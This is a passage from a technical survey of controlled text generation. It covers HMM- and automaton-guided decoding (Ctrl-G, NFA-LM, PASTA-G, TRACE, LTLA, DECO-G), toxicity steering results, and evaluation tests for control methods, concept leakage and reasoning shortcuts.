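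The other quality scores are harder to compare because each average covers only the cases where that method succeeded. Ctrl-G scored higher than NFA-LM. Sun and Meel attribute this to Ctrl-G's exact probabilities, but errors of 0.3% are unlikely to lower quality by 0.2 points. Ctrl-G failed mostly on the larger rules, so its average probably covers easier cases. Comparing the methods only on rules that both completed would test this.

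GPT-5.6 Luna was fast and got the highest score, although it graded its own writing. Prompting a strong model may still be the better choice for an application that can check each output and try again. The test also used rules designed to produce enormous DFAs, such as requiring a keyword to occur an odd number of times, which few people would want. It shows that NFA-LM can handle such rules, but the database grammar is better evidence that developers need to handle them.

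### Nested grammars

No finite automaton can check brackets nested to an arbitrary depth, because it would have to track an unlimited number of open brackets. JSON, SQL and most programming languages allow such nesting. A pushdown automaton handles it by adding a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. Reading "[" puts a symbol on the stack, and only "]" removes it. The version that Scribner and colleagues use accepts a text if the stack is empty at the end. The automaton must also be deterministic, but it can still handle the grammars that standard parsers for programming languages can process.

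If the text has a maximum length, a DFA could in principle replace the stack by having one state for each possible stack. With two kinds of bracket and up to 20 open at once, there are about 2 million possible stacks. PASTA-G, a method by Scribner and colleagues that combines a pushdown automaton with an HMM, avoids listing them.

Their method splits the stack into its top symbol v and the rest, W. Before the automaton can touch W, it has to remove v and everything it has placed above W in the meantime. The probability of emptying the whole stack in k tokens is therefore

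P(empty vW in k | q, z) = Σ P(remove v in u, reaching q′ and z′ | q, z) · P(empty W in k − u | q′, z′),

summed over the number of tokens u and the states q′ and z′. Here q is the automaton's state and z is the HMM's. The software computes the first factor in advance for every single stack symbol and every length, starting with the shortest. It can then handle any stack by applying the formula to one symbol after another.

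Suppose two round brackets are open, four tokens remain, and each token is "(" or ")" with probability 0.5. The text has to end when the last bracket closes. Closing one bracket takes one token, ")", with probability 0.5, or three tokens, "())", with probability 0.125. To close both in exactly four tokens, one must take one token and the other three, in either order, so the probability is 0.5 · 0.125 + 0.125 · 0.5 = 0.125.

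The stored table grows with the square of the number of hidden states in the HMM, because it needs an entry for every pair of starting and ending states. For a 100-token text, two stack symbols and an automaton with one state, an HMM with 128 hidden states requires about 3.3 million entries, and one with 32,768 requires about 215 billion. The number of multiplications needed to evaluate a stack at generation time is also proportional to the square of the text length times the square of the number of hidden states.

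Scribner and colleagues tested PASTA-G on sequences of one kind of bracket, with lengths from 1 to 10, using random HMMs with two hidden states. Its probabilities matched those computed by listing every possible sequence. Ctrl-G's running time grew exponentially with sequence length, while PASTA-G's grew quadratically. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the exponential growth must come from the way they built the DFA. For one kind of bracket, a DFA only has to count how many are open, which takes about half as many states as there are tokens. With two kinds, exponential growth would be unavoidable, because the DFA would have to track the order of the open brackets.

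Scribner and colleagues did not use PASTA-G to control text from a language model. Doing so would first require matching the model's tokens to the grammar's symbols, since a language model may write "]}" as one token where the grammar expects two symbols. They leave this problem open. Until someone solves it, grammar masking remains the practical choice for nested formats.

Extending NFA-LM's sampling approach to general context-free grammars looks even harder. A polynomial-time approximation algorithm exists, but Sun and Meel report that the best known bound on its running time grows with the 57th power of the text length.

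### Attributes that no automaton defines

A DFA can ban a list of insults, but it can't define "non-toxic". Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, replace the yes-or-no rule with a classifier that gives a finished text a probability p(s | text) of having the attribute s. During generation, their system, TRACE, needs the expected value of this probability:

p(s | text so far) = Σ p(continuation | text so far) · p(s | whole text), summed over all continuations.

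As in Ctrl-G, an HMM supplies the probabilities of the continuations. The sum is still infeasible for an arbitrary neural classifier, which would have to read each continuation separately. Weng and colleagues therefore use a classifier that multiplies one weight per token:

p(s | x) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ), with every weight between 0 and 1.

Let Vₜ(z) be the average product of the weights of all tokens after position t, given that the HMM is in state z at that position. Then Vₙ(z) = 1, and

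Vₜ(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) · m(z′) · Vₜ₊₁(z′), summed over z′,

where m(z′) is the average weight of a token that state z′ emits. This is the recurrence from Ctrl-G with token weights in place of an automaton. For each candidate token, the software multiplies the weights of the text so far by the average of Vₜ(z) over the possible hidden states.

Suppose the keyword in the previous section's two-state HMM is an insult with weight 0.2, and all other words have weight 1. State A emits the insult 10% of the time and state B 60%, so the average word weight is 0.92 in state A and 0.52 in state B. With one token left, that token's expected weight is 0.7 · 0.92 + 0.3 · 0.52 = 0.80 from state A and 0.68 from state B. TRACE therefore favors a harmless word that leads to state A over one that leads to state B, because an insult is less likely to follow it.

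#### Results on toxicity

Weng and colleagues fitted the weights to toxicity scores from Perspective, a public scoring service, then used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The table below includes DPO, which retrains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic output | Perplexity | Diversity |
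|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger steering | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

TRACE reduced toxicity as much as retraining did and preserved more of the model's variety. On Gemma 2B, it lowered the toxicity rate from 23% to 2%, compared with 6% for retraining with DPO. Generation took about 10% longer than usual. Fitting the HMM took about 20 hours on one processor, mostly to sample text, but adding a new attribute then took about ten seconds.

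Perspective provided the scores for both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from fitting its mistakes. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini rated the Gemma outputs from 1 (toxic) to 5. The average was 4.39 for the original model, 4.65 for DPO and 4.69 for TRACE. This confirms that toxicity fell, but TRACE scored only slightly higher than DPO.

These results are surprisingly good for such a crude classifier, which gives "stupid" the same weight in an insult as in "nobody here is stupid". When Weng and colleagues compared how well classifiers fit the toxicity scores, the product of token weights had a loss of 0.386, while a neural classifier had a loss of only 0.007. Yet TRACE did better than FUDGE, which relies on a neural network's prediction. An exact calculation with a simple classifier can apparently work better than a rough prediction with a complex one. It probably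 helps that toxicity depends heavily on individual words.

#### Combining attributes and imitating characters

To combine attributes, Weng and colleagues multiply their estimated probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are independent given the text. They tested this by asking for text that is both political and non-toxic:

| Control | Prompts with at least one toxic output | Political relevance, 0 to 1 | Perplexity |
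|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 2.6% | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political | 24.4% | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.344 | 29.7 |
| Both, stronger political steering | 2.4% | 0.516 | 32.8 |

Adding the second attribute did not weaken the first. But the two attributes did not conflict significantly in this dataset, so the test doesn't show what happens when they do.

Weng and colleagues also adapted the method to 76 fictional and historical characters, using about 300 questions and answers for each. Fitting a character's weights took about three seconds. TRACE scored higher than prompting for most characters, but the score was the probability given by the same classifier that steered the text. In the printed example for Thor, the model writes about Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god" rather than speaking as Thor. Token weights seem to capture a character's vocabulary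 better than their voice.

### The gap between the HMM and the language model

NFA-LM's error bound is measured against the HMM's probabilities, which may be wrong. In the previous section's three-token example, the HMM's probability of a later keyword was 0.283, while the language model's true probability was 0.05. An estimate within 0.3% of the HMM's figure would still be more than five times too high. PASTA-G and TRACE have the same limitation because they compute exact answers about an approximate model.

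#### Giving the HMM more context

The gap exists partly because an HMM retains little information about earlier text. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about someone being fired "after just one". Whether that person is a coach or an employee barely changes the HMM's prediction of the next word, although "season" is a natural continuation only for the coach.

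Their method, LTLA, lets the language model read the text so far and leaves the HMM to predict the rest:

q(continuation | text so far) = Σ q_neural(z | text so far) · q_HMM(continuation | z), summed over z.

A single linear layer converts the language model's last hidden vector into probabilities for the HMM's states. The transition and emission tables stay the same for every text, so the software can still compute the backward values once and reuse them. It scores candidates for the next token by reading the hidden vector once and taking one ordinary HMM step for each candidate, because running the language model again for every word in the vocabulary would be far too slow.

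LTLA lowered the perplexity of the HMM's predicted continuations by 10% to 15%, and by 60% for the next token alone. The benefit for controlled text was smaller. On CommonGen, LTLA reached a BLEU score of 32.1, compared with 29.0 for a standard HMM and 31.5 for the earlier Ctrl-G, which used a larger HMM. In a separate comparison with sentences of at most 20 tokens, LTLA scored 30.3 and a standard HMM scored 30.1.

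On the toxicity test, 1.5% of prompts led to at least one toxic output with LTLA, compared with 1.6% with TRACE. The full results show that this share fell from 25.4% to 1.5% overall, though Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe the change as a fall in average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015. A standard HMM achieves nearly all of this improvement. LTLA adds about 14% to generation time.

It also allows HMM guidance of models that describe images, because the hidden vector contains information from the image. For captions of hateful memes, guidance lowered a toxicity score from 0.249 to 0.188, compared with 0.224 for a prompt that asked the model to avoid offensive language. It also raised perplexity from 2.4 to 3.6.

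A better reading of the text can't remove the gap entirely, because the HMM's predictions depend on the past only through its current state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that h states can carry at most log₂ h bits of information about the past, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768. LTLA makes better use of those bits but doesn't raise the limit.

#### Correcting the HMM with particles

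Dang and colleagues accept an imperfect HMM and correct its errors with sequential Monte Carlo. The HMM helps propose tokens, and the language model's probabilities determine the weights of the resulting texts.

In the three-token example, HMM guidance puts the keyword second in 15.7% of texts instead of the correct 51.3%. The language model gives the second position a probability of 0.05 and the other possible position 0.0475. Dividing each probability by that position's share of the proposals gives weights of 0.318 and 0.056, and resampling with these weights restores the correct share.

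The same weights correct for an NFA counting texts more than once, so this method can use an NFA without NFA-LM's sampling procedure. Dang and colleagues can also use the HMM to score unfinished texts, so that resampling favors those likely to succeed. On CommonGen, this improved results further with the same number of particles.

Like any use of sequential Monte Carlo, the correction becomes exact only as the number of particles approaches infinity, and Dang and colleagues do not bound the error for a fixed number. A developer can partly check the HMM by comparing the probability it assigns to meeting a rule with the share of the language model's unconstrained texts that meet it. A large difference suggests that the HMM is inaccurate, but agreement at the start of a text doesn't show that it will be accurate later.

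### Separating the format from the task

The texts used to fit the HMM also matter. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) found in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* that Ctrl-G can fail badly with a chat model if the HMM learns from samples generated without a prompt. Such samples are often generic offers of help, so an HMM fitted to them assigns low probability to a long solution to a math problem. When Deng and colleagues required the phrase "The final answer is", the guidance pushed Llama to write it before doing any reasoning.

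Their system, DECO-G, fits the HMM to more than a million answers to 1,000 instructions. The language model's prompt then contains only the task, while the HMM and an automaton enforce the format. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Outlines enforces the format by masking.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format in the prompt, plain sentence | 82.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
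| Format in the prompt, JSON | 51.8% | 74.8% | 61.4% |
| Outlines, plain sentence | 81.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Outlines, JSON | 75.7% | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Ctrl-G | 61.6% | 84.9% | 88.7% |
| DECO-G | 85.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the gains partly to freeing the language model from handling the format, but the evidence for this is mixed. When prompted, Llama followed the plain-sentence format in 96.3% of its answers and had an overall accuracy of 82.3%. If malformed answers counted as wrong, its accuracy on the well-formed ones was 82.3/96.3, or 85.5%, about the same as DECO-G's. The same calculation gives 92.9% for Qwen3, higher than DECO-G's 91.7%. Only Qwen2.5 shows an improvement beyond better formatting, with 88.6% for DECO-G compared with 85.3% for well-formed prompted answers.

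For the Qwen models, Deng and colleagues also squared the HMM's estimate to strengthen the guidance, because these models concentrate most of their probability on a few tokens. Part of the advantage over Ctrl-G may come from this setting. DECO-G usually beat the alternatives by a small margin on two other tasks, extracting the participants in news events and grading summaries.

One of DECO-G's two changes to reduce the computation in HMM guidance is to use only the 200 most probable of 4,096 hidden states when predicting tokens. These states hold about 98% of the probability, and using only them changed accuracy on GSM8K by between −1.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Generation took 1.67 times as long as without constraints, compared with 3.08 times for the full HMM and 2.64 times for Outlines.

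The other change keeps the automaton small for templates with several blanks, such as "The attacker is … The target is …". If each of five blanks can hold one to five tokens, there are 3,125 combinations of lengths. The length of a blank no longer matters once the next fixed phrase begins, so DECO-G merges the paths there. The number of states then grows in proportion to the number of blanks. A developer with a rule like this can keep a deterministic automaton and doesn't need NFA-LM.

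## Testing whether the control works and the code means what it says

DECO-G, Outlines and Ctrl-G can all force an answer into the same format, but with Llama 3.1 8B their accuracy on the same math problems ranged from 62% to 85%. Meeting a rule is therefore weak evidence that the text is good. Latent codes may also steer the text without meaning what their names suggest. The table lists six tests in the order a developer should run them.

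| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the finished text with a program, or with an evaluator that took no part in training | The system satisfies its own classifiers but not the rule |
| 2. Judge quality on the same instances for every method, and count the outputs that pass both tests | The text obeys the rule but nobody can use it |
| 3. Change one code value and hold the rest | The value does nothing, or changes other properties too |
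| 4. Request combinations of attributes absent from training | The model has memorized whole combinations |
| 5. Test named units for concept leakage | A unit carries information that its name doesn't mention |
| 6. Prompt the same model and a current stronger one | The code adds nothing useful |

### Checking the finished text

A program that checks a hard rule should read the final string, not the tokens or the code, to catch mistakes such as accepting "carpet" for "car".

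Testing control over attributes such as sentiment requires an evaluator separate from the classifiers used to train or steer the generator. In the experiments on classifier inversion, the text scored well with the generator's own classifiers but near chance with separate ones.

Even a separate evaluator can mislead. In Bing and Shao's results, the evaluator's default answers for gibberish happened to match most of a single held-out combination of attributes. It found the requested gender in 100% of Llama's texts with every random seed, but the requested cuisine in only 5%, where guessing would give 20%. The texts had an average perplexity of 1,181, compared with 43 for text generated from the codes of real reviews. Developers can detect such default answers by running the evaluator on scrambled text, requesting every value of each attribute and reporting the results for each attribute separately.

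The evaluator's ordinary errors also distort the measured success rate. Hu and colleagues measured 85.1% success at controlling sentiment with a classifier that was about 90% accurate. If the classifier errs equally often on positive and negative texts, a true success rate p produces a measured rate of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so a measured rate of 85.1% implies a true rate of about 94%. This correction assumes that the classifier is as accurate on generated text as on real reviews, and checking that requires labeling a sample of the output by hand.

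### Counting outputs that pass both tests

Suppose that all of method A's texts meet the rule, but people accept only 60% of them. For method B, 80% of texts meet the rule, and people accept 90% of all its texts. A meets the rule more often, but only 60% of its texts pass both tests. B's share is 0.8 · 0.9 = 72% if the two properties are independent, and between 70% and 80% even if they aren't, so a larger share of B's texts pass both tests in either case.

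B is also more practical if a program can check the rule, because the developer can discard the 20% of outputs that fail and try again. Finding A's unacceptable texts requires a person or a good evaluator of quality. In the human evaluation of Ctrl-G, this combined measure was 79% for insertions, even though every insertion met its constraints.

With 100 outputs per method, the 12-point difference between A and B has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 500 outputs per method, the standard error falls to 3.0 points.

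When a quality score covers only a method's own successes, as in Sun and Meel's test, a developer can make the methods comparable by giving every failure the lowest grade. The last column below does this on their scale from 1 to 4.

| Method | Successes only | Failures graded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt | 2.93 | 2.18 |
| Ctrl-G with Gemma | 2.71 | 1.74 |
| Gemma, prompt | 2.70 | 1.77 |
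| NFA-LM with Gemma | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| XGrammar with Gemma | 1.84 | 1.84 |

NFA-LM moves from fourth place to first. The recalculation heavily penalizes a good text that narrowly misses the rule, so it suits applications where such a text is useless.

Perplexity is a quick substitute for human judgment, and considering it can change how methods rank. Meta-CTRL controlled attributes better than Bing and Shao's label-to-code predictor, but its text had about three times the perplexity. But low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality. The repetitive restaurant reviews from Langevin sampling had a perplexity of only 2.3.

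### Changing one value at a time

To test a single code value, a developer changes it, keeps everything else the same (including the random seed), and measures the intended property and all the others. Text also varies for unrelated reasons, so a useful baseline is to replace the value with one from another text that has the same label. Only incidental wording should then change.

Bing and Shao ran a strict version of this test. They took the codes of two texts that differ in all four attributes, moved the part for one attribute from the first code into the second, and generated a text. They counted the text as correct only if it had that attribute from the first text and the other three from the second. The synthetic data in the table have four attributes with four values each.

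| Model | Data | All four attributes correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Synthetic | 26.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Synthetic | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2 | Synthetic | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Restaurant reviews | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Restaurant reviews | 4.7% | 2.5% |

A low score can also mean that the generator is weak. On the held-out combination of restaurant attributes, the smaller Llama got each attribute right 63.8% of the time on average when given unaltered codes of single reviews. If its errors on the four attributes were independent, it would get all four right about 17% of the time. The 6.3% after swapping is well below this, which suggests that the parts of the code depend on each other.

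The same system can still follow requests for whole combinations fairly well, because the label-to-code predictor sets all four parts together. A rule that changes only the sentiment part works only if the parts work separately, and there is little evidence that they do for these reviews.

### Combinations absent from training

A model trained on positive reviews of Italian restaurants and negative reviews of Mexican ones has had examples of both "positive" and "Mexican." If it can't write a positive review of a Mexican restaurant, it has learned the combinations in its training data instead of the separate attributes.

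*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024) uses four sets of reviews to test control on combinations of attributes held out of training. The easy version holds out one combination at a time and averages the results. A harder version holds out half of the combinations, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in the two halves differ as much as possible. For datasets with only two attributes, it trains on just enough combinations to include every attribute value.

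The table gives average accuracy per attribute. CTRL trains a language model on texts that begin with their labels. Dis-Lens searches for a code where the regions for the requested attributes overlap. The density method, by Gu and colleagues, maps each attribute's codes to a Gaussian.

| Method | Easy version, seen | Easy version, unseen | Harder version, seen | Harder version, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
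| CTRL | 78.9% | 75.1% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Dis-Lens | 84.8% | 55.6% | 85.5% | 49.5% |
| Density method | 73.6% | 49.9% | 78.2% | 50.1% |

Dis-Lens is the best of the three on familiar combinations but loses about 30 points or more on new ones, so a developer who tested only familiar combinations would choose the wrong method.

The loss in accuracy also depends on which combinations the benchmark holds out. On restaurant reviews, CTRL lost almost nothing when the benchmark held out a random half, but 5.7% of its accuracy when the two halves were as different as possible. A small loss can also result from low accuracy to begin with. PPLM lost only 3.7% on average because its accuracy was about 41% even on combinations it had seen.

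### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a named unit also carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. For example, a unit called "formal" might have a value of 0.90 for formal restaurant reviews and 0.95 for formal medical texts. A person would read both values as formal, but the generator can learn that 0.95 goes with medical vocabulary. A user who raises the unit from 0.90 to 0.95 to make a review slightly more formal may then get medical terms in it.

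Some connection between formality and medicine is legitimate, because medical texts really are more formal on average. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore compares the unit with the true labels. Leakage between concepts A and B means that

I(score for A; true label of B) > I(true label of A; true label of B),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A score can also leak information about the model's final answer. In a text generator, this would be information about the wording that goes beyond the named concept.

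*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a simple experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues that shows the effect. A model classifies a handwritten digit as odd or even using only its scores for the concepts "3" and "4". With true yes-or-no labels, it could answer correctly for these two digits but would have to guess for the other eight, half of which are odd. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 60%. The model nevertheless reached high accuracy because its scores were probabilities, and small differences between them revealed which of the other digits was shown.

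*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this comparison as a test, measuring leakage as the accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. The measure doesn't apply to models with a bypass around the concepts, because they can legitimately exceed that limit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more detailed test. It trains one linear classifier to predict the answer from the true labels of the concepts least related to it, and another to predict the answer from the model's scores for the same concepts. Leakage is present if the second classifier predicts better. A developer of a text generator could similarly test whether the scores of the unit "formal" predict the topic of the text better than true labels of formality do.

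One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc. In the example, 0.90 and 0.95 would both become 1. Rounding also discards legitimate information about how formal a text is.

The usual objection to leakage is that it makes interventions unreliable. Setting a concept to its correct value can lower a model's accuracy, because the change erases the hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this damage is avoidable, and that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, one model had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. Training penalized it for wrong answers when all named concepts had their true values, which taught it to use those values. A second model had only the named concepts and little leakage.

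| Measure | Named concepts only | With unnamed units and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at identifying birds | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (1 is perfect) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The larger model also responded well when people corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each kind of bird matched those in the smaller model. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

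This is good evidence that interventions can be useful despite leakage, at least in an image classifier. Text generators also need unnamed information, so what matters in practice is whether changing a named unit still has the intended effect. The single-value test checks this more directly than a measure of leakage does.

### Comparing with a prompt

The controlled system can be compared with prompting the same model, to see how much the code adds, and with prompting a stronger current model, to see whether the system is worth building. Both prompted models need the same information as the controlled system and a comparable budget, including retries if a program can check the rule. In Sun and Meel's test, GPT-5.6 Luna could have made 15 attempts in the time NFA-LM with Gemma took for one, so Luna's single-attempt success rate probably understates what prompting can achieve.

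Comparisons between trained control methods and prompting go out of date quickly. In the 2024 benchmark of attribute combinations, ChatGPT averaged 54.0% with five examples in its prompt, while the best trained method averaged 79.8%. That version of ChatGPT dates from 2023, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether current models still need such training.

### When a rule holds but its purpose fails

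A system can follow a rule perfectly without achieving the rule's purpose. For example, a system banned from using the word "cheap" can still write "costs next to nothing". In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, blocking every word on a list of offensive words reduced toxic outputs by only about 15%. A rule can also be too broad, since a ban on "cheap" also blocks "not cheap".

Rules over a code don't need lists of words, but they depend on the code's labels being right. Suppose a unit labeled "medical advice" recognizes 80% of medical texts and misses the other 20%, which are about diet. A developer writes three rules that use this unit to add a warning, leave out doses and recommend seeing a doctor. All three fail on the same 20% of texts. If the rules failed independently, at least one would work on 99.2% of medical texts. Adding more rules that rely on the same unit does not protect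 against a wrong label.

Such errors are likely when a model supplies the labels, as in Steerling's concept library. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that image classifiers learn less accurate concepts from vision-language models' labels than from experts' labels. The paper's method combines the two sources and improved the concepts even when experts had labeled only 1% of the data. A similar approach may work for text. At a minimum, someone should label a random sample by hand for each concept that a rule uses.

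### Reasoning shortcuts

Research on neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logic, has studied a related failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model learns concepts with the wrong meaning but still satisfies the rules and gives the right answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it formally as a distribution over concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

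Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The network is trained only on whether stopping was correct. Because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, the network may swap the two labels. The car still stops whenever it should, so the mistake can't be detected from its decisions or the rule. If an ambulance then reuses the network with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

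More data helps only if it rules out wrong readings that fit the existing data. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums still come out right. Training it on 5 + 5 = 10 as well forces it to read 5 correctly, which also fixes 4. Then adding 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data fixes 3, which fixes 2.

Marconato and colleagues also suggest training on products, but this isn't enough for the original two examples, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets every sum and product right.

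Developers can look for such ambiguities before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and studies when a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. The countrss tool estimates how many shortcuts a task allows.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another reasoning shortcut, in which the model satisfies the rules trivially. A network trained mainly on "if medical advice, then express uncertainty" could learn never to activate the medical concept, so the rule would always hold without ever making the model express uncertainty.

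The table summarizes the main remedies that Marconato and colleagues review.

| Remedy | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Penalizes wrong concepts directly | Unlabeled combinations may stay wrong, and labels are expensive |
| Add rules or tasks | Breaks symmetries between concepts | A suitable rule may not exist |
| Reconstruct the input from the concepts | Discourages merging two concepts | Concepts can still swap meanings |
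| Process separate objects separately | Prevents concepts from moving between objects | The software must first separate the objects |
| Train several models to disagree | Shows which concepts are uncertain | The concepts themselves do not improve |

None of the four remedies that researchers have tested on driving images removed all shortcuts, and one of those was labeling the concepts.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts might also affect neuro-symbolic models that generate data, unless a penalty for poor reconstruction happens to prevent them. The argument also applies to Li and Rush's labels. A model that swaps the labels "food" and "price" would still satisfy their coverage penalty if the table lists both fields. The other two penalties discourage this for copied words, and the high precision of the labels on restaurant data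 suggests that they succeed. For paraphrases, however, a model could still swap the labels without increasing the penalties.

The ambulance example suggests also testing the concepts in a rule that was not used in training. For example, after training on descriptions that mention both food and price, a developer could ask for one that mentions the price but not the food. If the two labels have swapped meanings, the text will mention the food and leave out the price.
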